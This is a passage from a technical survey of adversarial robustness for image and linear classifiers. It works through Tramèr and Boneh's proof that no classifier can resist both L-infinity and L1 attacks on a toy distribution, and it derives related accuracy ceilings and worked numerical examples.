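Several groups had connected sparsity with L∞ robustness before the exact solution appeared in 2019. Tsipras and colleagues compared ordinary and adversarial training of a support vector machine on the toy distribution. When η is at least 4/√d and p0 is at most 0.975, ordinary training gives a clean accuracy above 99% but a robust accuracy below 1% at an L∞ budget of 2η. Adversarial training at a budget above 2η gives the dense features zero weight, so the classifier relies on x0 alone.

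They then looked for the same pattern in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They trained linear classifiers to tell 5s from 7s and measured how strongly each pixel correlated with the label. The ordinary classifier gave weight even to pixels with very weak correlations. The classifier trained against an L∞ attack with a budget of 0.2, on pixel values between 0 and 1, gave no weight to pixels whose correlation fell below a threshold determined by that budget.

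In a further test, they trained classifiers in the ordinary way, using only the pixels most correlated with the label. Beyond a certain number of pixels, adding weaker ones raised clean accuracy and lowered robustness. With only a few strong pixels, the classifier was more robust than the adversarially trained one. Soft thresholding predicts roughly this pattern, although pixels are neither normally distributed nor independent, and the test was small, covering only one pair of digits.

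*Sparsity-based Defense against Adversarial Attacks on Linear Classifiers* (Marzi, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues, 2018) makes the input sparse instead of the weights. It assumes each image is a combination of only K out of N fixed patterns, such as wavelets (small localised ripples). The defence computes how strongly each pattern appears in the image, keeps the K strongest, sets the rest to zero and passes the result to a linear classifier. An L∞ attacker can no longer add up tiny changes over the whole image, because the defence discards most of them.

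Marzi and colleagues proved that, for weights drawn at random, the defence reduces the usual damage, ε‖w‖1, to about K/N of its size if the attacker does not know about the defence. If the attacker knows about it, the remaining damage is larger by some power of log N. Both results require the attack to be too weak to change which K patterns are strongest.

Marzi and colleagues tested the defence on a support vector machine that told 3s from 7s in MNIST. Without the defence, an L∞ attack of size 0.25, on pixel values between −1 and 1, cut accuracy from 98.2% to zero. When the defence kept only 2% of the patterns, accuracy fell by about 1 percentage point if the attacker did not know about the defence and about 4 if they did. These figures may overstate how well the defence works, because the attack takes a single step and assumes that the strongest patterns stay the same. Marzi and colleagues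 acknowledge that repeated steps can be more effective when the defence keeps more patterns.

Their analysis covers only L∞ attacks. Using patterns that cover few pixels helps defend against those attacks but makes L1 attacks more effective. An L∞ change of size ε can alter a pattern's strength by at most ε times the pattern's L1 norm, which is small when the pattern covers few pixels. An L1 change of size ε can alter it by up to ε times the pattern's largest entry. Since every pattern has an L2 norm of 1, one that covers few pixels must have a large entry.

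Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Sparse DNNs with Improved Adversarial Robustness*, studied sparse weights directly. They considered linear classifiers with the same clean accuracy t on two equally common classes. If D is the difference between the class means of the correctly classified inputs, then

accuracy under an L∞ attack of size ε ≤ (t/2) × w·D/(ε‖w‖1).

For L2 attacks, they measured the average distance from an input to the decision boundary, counting misclassified inputs as zero. This average equals (t/2) × w·D/‖w‖2. Dividing by ‖w‖1 favours sparse weights, while dividing by ‖w‖2 favours weights proportional to D, whether or not D is sparse.

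The L∞ result is only an upper bound, and choosing weights to maximize it makes the classifier too sparse. For a fixed D, the bound is highest when all the weight is on the feature with the largest difference in means. Suppose the worked example had a second strong feature with mean 0.9. At an L∞ budget of 0.04, a classifier that uses x0 alone would have 83.1% accuracy. Soft thresholding would keep both strong features, with weights 0.96 and 0.86, and reach 90.1%. In nonlinear networks, Guo and colleagues found that moderate sparsity improved robustness to both L∞ and L2 attacks, but too much sparsity reduced it.

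### Learning the weights from limited data

The formulas for the best weights assume that the defender knows μ. In practice, a training algorithm has to estimate μ from samples. Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi worked out how adversarial training of a linear classifier then behaves for normally distributed features and any Lp attack, as the numbers of samples and features grow in proportion. In simulations with 400 features, the measured accuracies for L2 and L∞ attacks closely matched their predictions.

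The effect on clean accuracy depends on whether some linear classifier classifies every training sample correctly even after the worst allowed change. When one does, which happens when there are few samples relative to features, training against L2 attacks does not change clean accuracy, while training against L1 or L∞ attacks lowers it. The difference again comes from the shape of the perturbation set. An L2 attack can push a sample the same distance towards a boundary of any orientation, so the boundary with the widest margin stays the same. L1 and L∞ attacks can push further in some directions than in others, so training against them changes the boundary's orientation.

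When no linear classifier classifies every attacked sample correctly, training against L2 attacks improves clean accuracy. Training against L∞ attacks improves it up to a certain attack budget, then lowers it. These improvements are possible only because the data are limited. If the defender knew μ, weights proportional to μ would give the best clean accuracy, and thresholding or capping them could only lower it.

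## The proof that no classifier resists both attacks

A neural network has more options than a linear classifier. It could ignore x0 whenever x0 looks suspicious, or check x0 against the dense features. Theorem 1 of Tramèr and Boneh shows that no such strategy works on the toy distribution once ε∞ = 2η and ε1 = 2. At that budget, every classifier satisfies

A∞ + A1 ≤ 1,

so its average accuracy is at most 1/2, and the two attacks are mutually exclusive perturbations. A classifier here is any rule that assigns +1 or −1 to each possible input, however complicated the rule is. In the running example, the budget is (0.04, 2).

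### Two fixed attacks

The proof does not need the worst attack on each classifier. It uses two simple attacks, the same for every classifier:

- The fixed L∞ attack subtracts 2ηy from every dense feature and leaves x0 alone.
- The fixed L1 attack replaces x0 with −x0 and leaves the dense features alone.

Both attacks stay within budget. The first changes no entry by more than 2η. The second changes only x0, and because x0 is always +1 or −1, flipping its sign changes it by 2.

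Each attack exactly reverses the features it changes. For the dense features, the reversal is the same shift as before. The sparse feature x0 equals y with probability p0, so −x0 equals −y with probability p0.

The linear argument used a slightly different L1 attack, which subtracted 2y from x0. That attack would not work here. On the 2.3% of inputs where x0 = −y, it would produce −3y, which never occurs in clean data, so a nonlinear classifier could read the label from it.

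### Four combinations of halves

Call x0 the sparse half of an input and x1 to xd the dense half. Call an example positive if its label is +1 and negative if its label is −1. Given the label, the two halves are independent. Reversing one half of a positive example therefore gives the same distribution as joining that half of a negative example to the other half of a positive one. There are four possible combinations, and the attacks produce two of them:

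| Example | Sparse half is typical of | Dense half is typical of |
|---|---|---|
| Positive, no attack | +1 | +1 |
| Negative, no attack | −1 | −1 |
| Positive, L∞ attack | +1 | −1 |
| Negative, L1 attack | +1 | −1 |
| Positive, L1 attack | −1 | +1 |
| Negative, L∞ attack | −1 | +1 |

The third and fourth rows have the same distribution, and so do the last two.

For any classifier, let p+− be the probability that it outputs +1 when the sparse half is typical of +1 and the dense half is typical of −1. Let p−+ be the probability that it outputs +1 when the sparse half is typical of −1 and the dense half is typical of +1. These two probabilities determine the classifier's accuracy against both fixed attacks.

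Under the L∞ attack, half of the examples are positive, and the classifier is right on a share p+− of them. The other half are negative, and it is right when it answers −1, which happens on a share 1 − p−+. So

accuracy under the fixed L∞ attack = ½(p+− + 1 − p−+).

Under the L1 attack, the two combinations trade places:

accuracy under the fixed L1 attack = ½(p−+ + 1 − p+−).

When we add the two lines, p+− and p−+ cancel, and the sum is 1. Classifiers can differ in how they divide this total between the two attacks, but none can increase it.

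The last step goes from the fixed attacks to worst-case attacks. An input counts towards robust accuracy only if the classifier labels it correctly after every allowed change, and the fixed attack is one of those changes. So A∞ is at most the accuracy under the fixed L∞ attack, and A1 is at most the accuracy under the fixed L1 attack. Hence A∞ + A1 ≤ 1.

### The same proof for a single pair of inputs

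Bhagoji and colleagues based their general theorem on pairs of inputs with opposite labels that an attacker can move to the same point. The toy distribution contains such pairs. For example, a positive input with x0 = 1 and x1 = 0.50 is paired with the negative input that has x0 = −1, x1 = 0.46, and every other dense feature also 0.04 lower. The two inputs are equally likely to occur, because x0 agrees with the label in both and each dense feature is equally far from its mean for that input's label.

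The attackers can bring these inputs together in two places:

- At x0 = 1, x1 = 0.46, the L∞ attacker has moved the positive input and the L1 attacker has moved the negative one.
- At x0 = −1, x1 = 0.50, the L1 attacker has moved the positive input and the L∞ attacker has moved the negative one.

The classifier gives one answer at each point, and that answer is wrong for one of the two inputs. It therefore fails in at least two of the four combinations of input and attack. Every input belongs to such a pair, so the average accuracy over the distribution is at most 1/2.

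### Which half did the attacker change?

In the running example, x0 and the sign of the dense sum agree on 95.6% of clean inputs, but on only 4.4% after either fixed attack. A classifier that checks for disagreement would therefore detect most inputs altered by these attacks.

But it still could not determine the correct label. Suppose x0 is +1 and the dense sum is −200. The label is +1 if an L∞ attacker altered the dense half, and −1 if an L1 attacker altered x0. When the two attacks are equally common, these explanations are equally likely, and nothing else in the input helps distinguish them. Abstaining does not raise robust accuracy either, since only correct labels count. *Perturbation type categorization for multiple adversarial perturbation robustness* (Maini, Chen and colleagues, 2022) proposes a defence that first guesses the attack type, but this kind of defence works only if the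 attacks leave different traces.

Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of inputs. If two labels are equally likely and their inputs have total variation distance T, the best possible accuracy is (1 + T)/2. Suppose an attacker tosses a fair coin to choose between the two fixed attacks. Positive and negative examples then both become the same equal mixture of the two mismatched combinations, so T is zero and no classifier can do better than 50% against this attacker.

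### What each attack leaves of five classifiers

The table gives the accuracies of five classifiers in the running example. The fourth is the nonlinear rule that Tramèr and Boneh designed for a different pair of budgets, rescaled so that each dense feature has weight 1.

| Classifier | No attack | Fixed L∞ | Fixed L1 | Worst L∞ | Worst L1 | Average of the worst two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
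| Sign of x0 | 97.7% | 97.7% | 2.3% | 97.7% | 0% | 48.9% |
| Sign of the dense sum | 97.7% | 2.3% | 97.7% | 2.3% | 97.6% | 49.9% |
| Sign of 94x0 + dense sum | 99.5% | 14.1% | 85.9% | 13.3% | 84.1% | 48.7% |
| Sign of 150 × sign(x0) + dense sum | 99.3% | 30.2% | 69.8% | 30.2% | 68.8% | 49.5% |
| Always +1 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The two fixed-attack columns add up to 100% in every row, as the proof requires. The worst attacks lower accuracy slightly further because they can adapt to the classifier and the input. When the classifier is the sign of x0, the fixed L1 attack flips x0 on every input, including the 2.3% where x0 was misleading, so it corrects the classifier's mistakes. The worst attack leaves those inputs unchanged and flips x0 on the rest, which reduces accuracy to zero.

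The fixed L1 attack changes only x0, so it has no effect on the dense sum. The worst L1 attack uses its budget on the dense features instead, but lowers the classifier's accuracy by only about 0.1 percentage points.

No classifier in the table has a better average than the one that always answers +1. The differences are larger in union accuracy, which is zero for the sign of x0, 2.3% for the dense sum and 50% for the constant answer. On this distribution and at this budget, a defender who expects the attacker to choose the attack for each input would do better to ignore the input.

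### Randomness, data and capacity

The proof also covers defences that choose their answers partly at random so that an attacker cannot predict them. If p+− and p−+ are probabilities over both the input and the classifier's random choices, the two accuracies still add up to 1. The result holds whether or not the attacker can see these choices, because the fixed attacks do not depend on them.

Researchers have disagreed about whether randomness helps against a single kind of attack. *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks* (2020) argues that for any deterministic defence, some mixture of classifiers has a better worst-case guarantee. In its experiments, a randomised classifier was more accurate than adversarial training by 13 percentage points under an L∞ attack and 18 points under an L2 attack. But Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues found in *On the Role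 of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification* (2023) that for any randomised classifier with two classes, some deterministic classifier does at least as well.

On the toy distribution, a random mixture of two rules can be more accurate under attack than either rule alone and still offer no overall gain. Suppose the classifier tosses a fair coin for each input to choose between the sign of x0 and the sign of the dense sum. An attacker who cannot see the coin can usually defeat only one of the two rules, so the union accuracy is about 48%, compared with zero and 2.3% for the rules on their own. But always answering +1 gives 50% without randomness. The general result depends on the restriction to two classes. *Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification*, by Heredia, Sammut and colleagues, constructs distributions with more classes on which randomising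 significantly lowers the best achievable error under attack.

More training data does not help either, because the theorem covers even a classifier designed with exact knowledge of p0, η and both attacks. If we trained a network on examples altered by the two fixed attacks in equal numbers, then in the long run every kind of input would appear as often with the label +1 as with −1. A network with enough capacity could memorise its training set, but it would still be right only half the time on new examples attacked this way.

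Keeping the classifier secret doesn't help the defender either. The fixed L∞ attack depends only on the label and η, and the fixed L1 attack depends only on x0, so the attacker needs to know about the data but never has to inspect or query the classifier. Tsipras and colleagues similarly observed that the L∞ attack works on any classifier that relies on the dense features, even when the classifiers are trained on separate samples. They suggested that this might help explain why adversarial examples made for one network often fool another. Neither fixed attack works on every classifier, though. For example, the L∞ attack doesn't change the sign of x0, so it has no effect on a classifier that uses only that sign. The theorem guarantees only that a classifier loses against one attack whatever it gains against the other.

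### What the theorem adds to earlier results

The structure of the proof comes from Tsipras and colleagues, who compared accuracy under an L∞ attack with clean accuracy. Their comparison is less exact because L∞-attacked positives and clean negatives have the same dense half but differ in x0, which is +1 in a share p0 of the attacked positives and 1 − p0 of the clean negatives. A given input can therefore be up to p0/(1 − p0) times as common among attacked positives as among clean negatives. This ratio is the factor in their bound on robust accuracy.

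As p0 approaches 1, this factor grows without limit and the bound becomes useless. When p0 = 1, the sign of x0 is always right, with or without the L∞ attack, so clean and robust accuracy do not conflict. The two attacks still conflict, because the L1 attack reverses x0 and makes the two distributions match exactly. This is why p0 does not appear in Theorem 1.

When Tramèr and Boneh submitted their paper to the NeurIPS conference in 2019, a reviewer pointed out that Demontis and colleagues had already studied the trade-off for linear classifiers, building on work by Xu and colleagues, and asked for a discussion of dual norms. Tramèr and Boneh acknowledged in their reply that they had missed this work and agreed that the results were similar. The main difference, they wrote, was that the trade-off on their distribution is inherent to any classifier, linear or not. They also pointed to their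 results on rotated and shifted images, which the earlier work did not cover.

Theorem 1 proves that no classifier, linear or not, can resist both attacks on this distribution. The dual norms describe how a linear classifier responds to the two attacks on any data, but they do not show that every linear classifier must fail. On suitable data, one might have a margin large enough to survive both.

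### Each attack must be resistible alone

The theorem is informative only when some classifier does well against the L∞ attack and another does well against the L1 attack, which depends on d, α and p0. If no classifier could resist one of the attacks, then trivially none could resist both. The definition of mutually exclusive perturbations allows this case, since two attacks that each erased the whole input would satisfy it.

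Consider the L∞ attack first. Its budget is 2η = 2α/√d. If this is 1 or more, the attacker can set x0 to zero and bring the mean of every dense feature to zero in the same change, which leaves no information about the label. Avoiding this requires

d > 4α²,

which for α = 2 means more than 16 dense features. Above that threshold, the attacker can still erase the dense half but cannot change the sign of x0. The best possible accuracy against the L∞ attack is then exactly p0, and the sign of x0 achieves it.

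Against the L1 attack, the sign of the dense sum has accuracy Φ(α − 2/√d). No classifier can exceed Φ(α), because the attacker can always spend half the budget on setting x0 to zero and leave only the dense half. So α has to be large enough for the dense features to be reliable together, and d has to be large enough for the term 2/√d to be small. With p0 = 0.977, some combinations look like this:

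| d | α | L∞ budget 2η | Best accuracy against L∞ alone | Dense sum's accuracy against L1 alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 | 1 | 50% | 93.3% |
| 200 | 2 | 0.28 | 97.7% | 96.8% |
| 10,000 | 2 | 0.04 | 97.7% | 97.6% |
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 0.002 | 97.7% | 53.2% |

In the first row, the L∞ attack is too strong for any classifier. In the last row, the dense features carry so little information that their sum predicts the label barely better than guessing, even without an attack. In the two middle rows, a defender could resist either attack alone but not both. Tramèr and Boneh made a similar check for their companion theorem on rotated and shifted images, using α = 2 and at least 200 dense features.

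With α fixed, the conflict persists as d grows, even though the L∞ budget shrinks towards zero (it is 0.004 at a million dense features). The L1 budget stays at 2, which is small compared with the L1 norm of a whole input (about 8,000 in the running example) but equals the full distance between the two values of x0.

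## How large the two attacks must be

Theorem 1 covers budgets of ε∞ = 2η and ε1 = 2, which let each attack exactly reverse its part of the input. With smaller budgets, L∞-attacked positives and L1-attacked negatives may no longer have the same distribution, and a classifier could exploit any difference. Tramèr and Boneh do not calculate how much this would help the classifier, but their argument extends to this case if we measure the difference by total variation distance.

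### A ceiling from two distances

Choose one L∞ attack and one L1 attack, both within budget. After the L∞ attack, the classifier answers +1 on a share a+ of positive examples and a share a− of negative ones. After the L1 attack, the shares are b+ and b−. Its accuracies are

L∞: ½(a+ + 1 − a−)  and  L1: ½(b+ + 1 − b−),

and their average is

½ + ¼[(a+ − b−) + (b+ − a−)].

Each difference in round brackets compares the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set, the inputs labelled +1. It cannot exceed the total variation distance between them. Let T1 be the distance between L∞-attacked positives and L1-attacked negatives, and T2 the distance between L1-attacked positives and L∞-attacked negatives. Then for every classifier,

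average accuracy ≤ ½ + ¼(T1 + T2).

At the full budgets both distances are zero, which gives Theorem 1. If both distances are 1, the ceiling is 100%, which does not limit any classifier.

Preprocessing the input does not raise the ceiling. Bhattacharyya, Feng and Srivastava (2025) note in *Approximating the Total Variation Distance between Gaussians* that applying a function to the data never increases the total variation distance, so rounding or clipping the features cannot make the attacked classes easier to tell apart.

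This bound has an exact version for a single attack. *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) defines an "adversarial total variation", which equals the ordinary total variation distance when the budget is zero. *Adversarial Risk via Optimal Transport and Optimal Couplings* (2019) proves that a distance of this kind determines the best robust accuracy for two classes. The bound for two attacks is only an upper limit, because a classifier must use the same rule for both pairs of distributions, and the best rule for one pair may be poor for the other.

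### Weakening the L∞ attack

If ε1 is at least 2 but ε∞ is below 2η, the L1 attack still replaces x0 with −x0, while the L∞ attack can subtract only ε∞y from each dense feature.

L∞-attacked positives then have dense means of η − ε∞, and L1-attacked negatives have dense means of −η. The distribution of x0 is the same in both groups. The means differ by 2η − ε∞ in each of d features, so the Euclidean distance between them is

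D = √d(2η − ε∞) = 2α − ε∞√d.

For two normal distributions with the same covariance, there is an exact formula for the total variation distance, which Devroye, Mehrabian and Reddad (2018) quote in *The total variation distance between high-dimensional Gaussians*. When every feature is independent with variance 1, it gives 2Φ(D/2) − 1. The second pair of distributions is a mirror image of the first, so T1 = T2 and

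average accuracy ≤ Φ(D/2) = Φ(α − ε∞√d/2).

In the running example this is Φ(2 − 50ε∞). The table compares it with what a simple classifier, the sign of c × sign(x0) + dense sum, achieves at an L1 budget of 2:

| ε∞ | Ceiling on average accuracy | Weight c | Union accuracy of the classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97.7% | 0 | 97.6% |
| 0.01 | 93.3% | 50 | 92.6% |
| 0.02 | 84.1% | 100 | 82.3% |
| 0.03 | 69.1% | 150 | 67.2% |
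| 0.04 | 50% | 200 | 48.5% |

The L∞ attack lowers the dense sum by 10,000ε∞, and flipping x0 lowers the classifier's score by 2c. These reductions are equal when c = 5,000ε∞. Both attacks then fool almost the same inputs, so the union accuracy is close to the average. Most of the remaining gap comes from the 2.3% of inputs on which x0 is misleading before any attack.

So the conflict weakens gradually as the L∞ budget shrinks. At ε∞ = 0.02, the L∞ attacker can still completely erase the dense features, but a classifier can resist both attacks on 82% of inputs.

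Extra L1 budget does little to make up for a weaker L∞ attack, because after flipping x0 the L1 attacker has to spread the rest of its budget over 10,000 dense features. At ε∞ = 0.03, a gap of 0.01 remains in each dense mean, and closing all of these gaps takes another 100 units. The ceiling therefore reaches 50% only at an L1 budget of 102.

### A classifier that limits the damage to x0

Theorem 11 of Tramèr and Boneh gives the nonlinear classifier with at least 65% union accuracy at budgets of 1.5η and 3. The theorem assumes α = 2, p0 = Φ(2) and at least 200 dense features. In the running example, the budgets are 0.03 and 3, and the classifier is the one in the table with c = 150.

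A typical positive input has x0 = 1 and a dense sum of 200. Without the sign function, its score would be 150x0 plus the dense sum, or 350. An L1 attacker who uses all 3 units on x0 would lower the score by 450, to −100, and the classifier would misclassify the input.

With the sign function, the score is again 350, but the L1 attack goes differently:

- A change of just over 1 moves x0 past zero. Its contribution drops from +150 to −150, a loss of 300.
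- Moving x0 any further has no effect.
- The attacker has almost 2 units left, which can lower the dense sum by only about 2.

The score is still 48, so the answer is correct. The L∞ attack lowers the dense sum by 300 but cannot change the sign of x0, so the score is 50.

The classifier resists both attacks when x0 agrees with the label and the dense sum, multiplied by the label, is above 152. This happens on 66.9% of all inputs (0.977 × Φ(0.48)). The ceiling of 69.1% still applies because it holds for every L1 budget of 2 or more.

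The printed proof of Theorem 11 contains a small mistake. It assumes that the worst L1 attack changes x0 by 2 units and a dense feature by 1, but changing x0 by just over 1 unit is enough to flip its sign. Against the stronger attack this allows, the printed classifier has a union accuracy of only 62.5% at d = 200. The theorem is still true, because a slightly smaller weight on sign(x0) repairs the proof. In the scale used here, the weight changes from 1.5√d to 1.5√d − 1, or from 150 to 149 in the running example. The union accuracy is then 65.1% at d = 200 and 67.2% at d = 10,000.

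### Mixing the attacks

This classifier resists either attack alone, but not a mix of the two. Suppose the attacker uses two thirds of the L∞ budget and one third of the L1 budget on the same input. The attacker can then change every feature by up to 0.02 and x0 by up to 1 more, which is enough to set x0 to zero and subtract ηy = 0.02y from each dense feature. Every attacked input then has x0 = 0 and dense features with mean zero, whatever its label, so no classifier can be right more than half the time.

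Neither attacker could make this change alone. Its L∞ norm is 1, which exceeds the budget of 0.03, and its L1 norm can be as large as 201, which exceeds the budget of 3.

The classifier with c = 150 has 66.9% accuracy against the union of the two attacks but only about 6.5% against the mixed attack, far below 50%. Flipping x0 takes just over a third of the L1 budget, and a pure L1 attacker can do almost nothing with the rest. A mixed attacker can instead use nearly two thirds of the L∞ budget, which lowers the dense sum by almost 200. Flipping x0 lowers the score by another 300, so the mixed attack lowers a typical score of 350 by about 500.

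In general, erasing the dense features takes a fraction η/ε∞ of the L∞ budget, and erasing x0 takes a fraction 1/ε1 of the L1 budget. A mixed attack can do both whenever

1/ε1 + η/ε∞ ≤ 1.

This includes budgets at which the pure attacks are quite weak. At ε∞ = 0.022 and ε1 = 11, the classifier that outputs the sign of 105 × sign(x0) + dense sum has a union accuracy of 78.6%, but a mixed attack still limits every classifier to 50% accuracy.

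The inequality is the same one that ruled out linear classifiers under the two pure attacks, because a linear classifier is exactly as accurate against the mixed attack as against the union.

### Why mixing gains nothing against a linear classifier

For a linear classifier, the mixed attack and the union of the two pure attacks fool exactly the same inputs, which is Tramèr and Boneh's Claim 3. It follows from the weighted average behind the octagonal penalty. A mixed change alters the classifier's margin by a weighted average of what two pure changes would do, so if it makes the classifier fail, at least one of the pure changes does too. Conversely, a mixed attacker can always put the whole weight on one attack.

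Claim 3 also gives a stronger result about linear classifiers than the earlier argument from mean margins. At budgets of 0.03 and 3, no classifier exceeds 50% accuracy against the mixed attack. By Claim 3, no linear classifier can then have a union accuracy above 50%, so the classifier in Theorem 11 had to be nonlinear.

*Provable robustness against all adversarial lp-perturbations for p ≥ 1* (Croce and Hein, 2019) gives a geometric version of the argument. The mixed changes form the convex hull of the two perturbation sets, the smallest convex set containing both. A linear classifier divides the space into two half-spaces. If both perturbation sets around an input lie in one half-space, so does their convex hull.

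The hull can be much larger than the union. Croce and Hein derived exact formulas for the radius of the largest L2 ball that fits inside each. With 10,001 features, an L∞ budget of 0.03 and an L1 budget of 3, the radius is 0.042 for the union and 0.3 for the hull. Any classifier that survives both pure attacks on an input therefore also survives every L2 change smaller than 0.042, or smaller than 0.3 if the classifier is linear. The hull's radius equals √(0.03 × 3), which agrees with the earlier inequality R∞ × R1 ≤ (R2)².

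For CIFAR-10 images, a classifier that resists L-infinity attacks with a budget of 8/255 and L1 attacks with a budget of 12 is guaranteed to resist L2 attacks up to a radius of 0.61 if it is linear, but only 0.22 in general. The usual L2 budget is 0.5, according to *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single lp-Threat Models via Quick Fine-Tuning* (2021), so the guarantee covers the usual L2 attack for linear classifiers but not for classifiers in general.

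Claim 3 extends to some nonlinear classifiers. Many neural networks are piecewise linear, meaning they divide the input space into convex regions and compute a linear function on each. If the region around an input contains both perturbation sets, it also contains their hull, so mixing the attacks does not help the attacker on that input. The classifier in Theorem 11 does not meet this condition because its score jumps where x0 = 0, which is a distance of 1 from every clean input, well within an L1 budget of 3.

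### Weakening the L1 attack

If ε∞ stays at 0.04 and the L1 budget shrinks instead, there is no conflict while ε1 is below 1, because neither attacker can change the sign of x0. A classifier that follows this sign has a union accuracy of 97.7%.

With a budget of 1.9, the L1 attacker can easily change the sign of x0, but cannot do so without leaving a trace. Moving x0 from −1 towards +1 gets it only as far as 0.9. An L∞ attacker, who can move x0 by at most 0.04, never produces that value. The defender can therefore use the following rule:

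- If x0 is within 0.04 of +1 or −1, answer with its sign.
- Otherwise, answer with the sign of the dense sum.

Under the L∞ attack, x0 always stays within 0.04 of its original value, so the rule is right on 97.7% of inputs. Under the L1 attack, moving x0 by at most 0.04 does not change the answer. Moving it further makes the rule switch to the dense sum, but the attacker then has less than 1.86 of the budget left to lower that sum.

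The rule thus survives both attacks whenever x0 agrees with the label and the dense sum, multiplied by the label, is at least 1.86. The two events are independent, so the union accuracy is at least

0.977 × Φ(1.981) = 95.4%.

The rule in effect guesses the attack type first, as the defence of Maini and colleagues does. They prove on their own toy task that different attack types can produce distinguishable distributions. In the example here, the attacks are distinguishable at an L1 budget of 1.9 but not at 2.

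The exact threshold is slightly below 2, because the L∞ attacker can also move x0. At ε∞ = 0.04, that attacker can reverse the dense features and also move x0 from 1 to 0.96. An L1 attacker with a budget of 1.96 can move x0 from −1 to 0.96, so the two attacked inputs match again. As the L1 budget passes 1.96, the best union accuracy drops from at least 95.4% to 50%.

A stronger L∞ attack lowers this threshold only slowly. For any ε∞ below 1, the defender can trust x0 when it is within ε∞ of +1 or −1. This rule works as long as ε1 + ε∞ is below 2. With an L∞ budget of 0.5, more than twelve times the amount needed to reverse the dense features, and an L1 budget of 1.4, the union accuracy is still about 95%.

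### When the sparse feature is normal

The drop is sudden because x0 takes only two values in clean data, so a value such as 0.9 is suspicious. For their theorem on rotated and shifted images, Tramèr and Boneh instead draw x0 from a normal distribution with mean y and standard deviation 1/α. In the running example, the standard deviation is 0.5 and the sign of x0 still matches y on 97.7% of clean inputs, but 0.9 is an ordinary value.

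They describe this change as a technicality that does not qualitatively affect their earlier results. That is correct for Theorem 1, because an L1 attacker with a budget of 2 can subtract 2y from x0 and reverse it exactly. The change makes a large difference when the attacker has less than the full budget.

Suppose that ε1 is at most 2 and ε∞ is at most 2η. The L1 attacker subtracts ε1y from x0, and the L∞ attacker subtracts ε∞y from each dense feature. L∞-attacked positives and L1-attacked negatives then differ by 2 − ε1 in the mean of x0 and by 2η − ε∞ in each dense mean. Dividing the first difference by the standard deviation 1/α puts all features on the same scale, and the formula for normal distributions gives

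average accuracy ≤ Φ(½√(α²(2 − ε1)² + (2α − ε∞√d)²)).

When both budgets are zero, the right-hand side is Φ(α√2), the best possible clean accuracy on this version of the data, which is 99.8% in the running example. When ε1 = 2, the right-hand side reduces to the earlier ceiling, Φ(α − ε∞√d/2).

At ε∞ = 0.04 the dense term vanishes and the ceiling is Φ(2 − ε1). The table compares it with the union accuracy that a classifier can achieve when x0 has two values:

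| L1 budget | Two-valued x0: achievable union accuracy | Normal x0: ceiling on average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 97.7% | 93.3% |
| 1 | 95.4% | 84.1% |
| 1.5 | 95.4% | 69.1% |
| 1.9 | 95.4% | 54.0% |
| 2 | 50% | 50% |

When x0 is normal, the conflict grows steadily with the L1 budget, just as it does with the L∞ budget.

The ceiling of 54.0% at an L1 budget of 1.9 is slightly loose because it ignores that the L∞ attacker can move x0 by 0.04. Including that move reduces the difference in the mean of x0 from 0.1 to 0.06 and lowers the ceiling to Φ(0.06), or 52.4%. The linear classifier that takes the sign of 215x0 plus the dense sum comes close, with a union accuracy of 51.7%. By Claim 3, it has the same accuracy against the mixed attack. The mixed attack's perturbation set is convex and symmetric, so the theorem of Bhagoji and colleagues applies and implies that no classifier can do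 noticeably better against that attack.

Nonlinear classifiers can still have an advantage against the pure attacks when x0 is normal. At budgets of 0.03 and 3, the classifier that outputs the sign of 150 × sign(x0) + dense sum has a union accuracy of about 67%, almost the same as when x0 takes only two values. Taking the sign of x0 helps under any distribution where that sign is reliable and small L∞ changes rarely flip it.

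## What the proof assumes about the data and the labels

Theorem 1 covers every classifier, so a defender can avoid its limit only if the data, the attacks or the meaning of a correct answer differ from those in the toy task. Smaller attack budgets are one such difference. The others are easiest to see if we keep the budget at (0.04, 2) and change one thing at a time in the running example.

### A feature that survives both attacks

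The L∞ attack reverses the dense features, the L1 attack reverses x0, and a classifier has no other features to use. Suppose each input also had 100 medium features, each normal with mean 0.5y and variance 1, and independent of all other features given the label. For a positive example, the sum of these medium features has mean 50 and standard deviation 10.

- An L∞ attacker can lower each medium feature by 0.04, which brings the mean of the sum down to 46.
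- An L1 attacker can lower the sum by 2 in total, which brings its mean down to 48.

Even the stronger of these attacks leaves the mean of the sum 4.6 standard deviations above zero. A classifier that outputs the sign of this sum therefore errs on at most about two inputs in a million under either attack.

For k features with mean sy, where s is the shift and y is the label, the sign of their sum has accuracy Φ((s − ε∞)√k) under the L∞ attack and Φ(s√k − ε1/√k) under the L1 attack. A classifier of this kind can resist both attacks only if the shift s is well above ε∞ and the total shift sk is well above ε1. The dense features have a large total shift, 200, but each is shifted by only 0.02. The sparse feature has a large shift, but its total is only 1.

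The total variation bound limits how much any such leftover signal can help. If the two fixed attacks leave some features unchanged, L∞-attacked positives and L1-attacked negatives differ only in those features. If those features are also independent of the rest given the label, the ceiling on average accuracy is the best accuracy achievable from them alone. A single unchanged feature with mean 0.5y would raise the ceiling from 50% to 69.1%.

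A feature can also survive because the attacker is not allowed to change it. Chandrasekaran, Tang and colleagues (2019), in *Rearchitecting Classification Frameworks For Increased Robustness*, analyzed this case on the same distribution, with an L∞ attacker who cannot change k of the dense features. They justify the restriction on the grounds that some properties define an object. For example, an attacker who changes the octagonal outline of a stop sign has arguably made a different object.

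The sign of the average of the k protected features is correct with probability Φ(η√k), with or without the L∞ attack. (The printed formula has the inverse of Φ where it should have Φ.) Chandrasekaran and colleagues point out that this probability exceeds 99% once k is at least 9/η², so clean and robust accuracy can both be close to 99%. In the running example, 9/η² is 22,500, more than the 10,000 dense features available. Protecting fewer features still helps, including against the L1 attack, because that attack barely affects a sum of many features. A classifier that uses only the protected features has a union accuracy of 83.1% with 2,500 of them and 91.7% with 5,000.

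Protecting a feature in practice is a separate problem. Chandrasekaran and colleagues concede that assuming an attacker has no access to an added feature is too strong. For road signs, they read the sign's shape from laser-scanner measurements instead of the camera image, which works as long as the attacker tampers only with the image.

### Halves that carry information about each other

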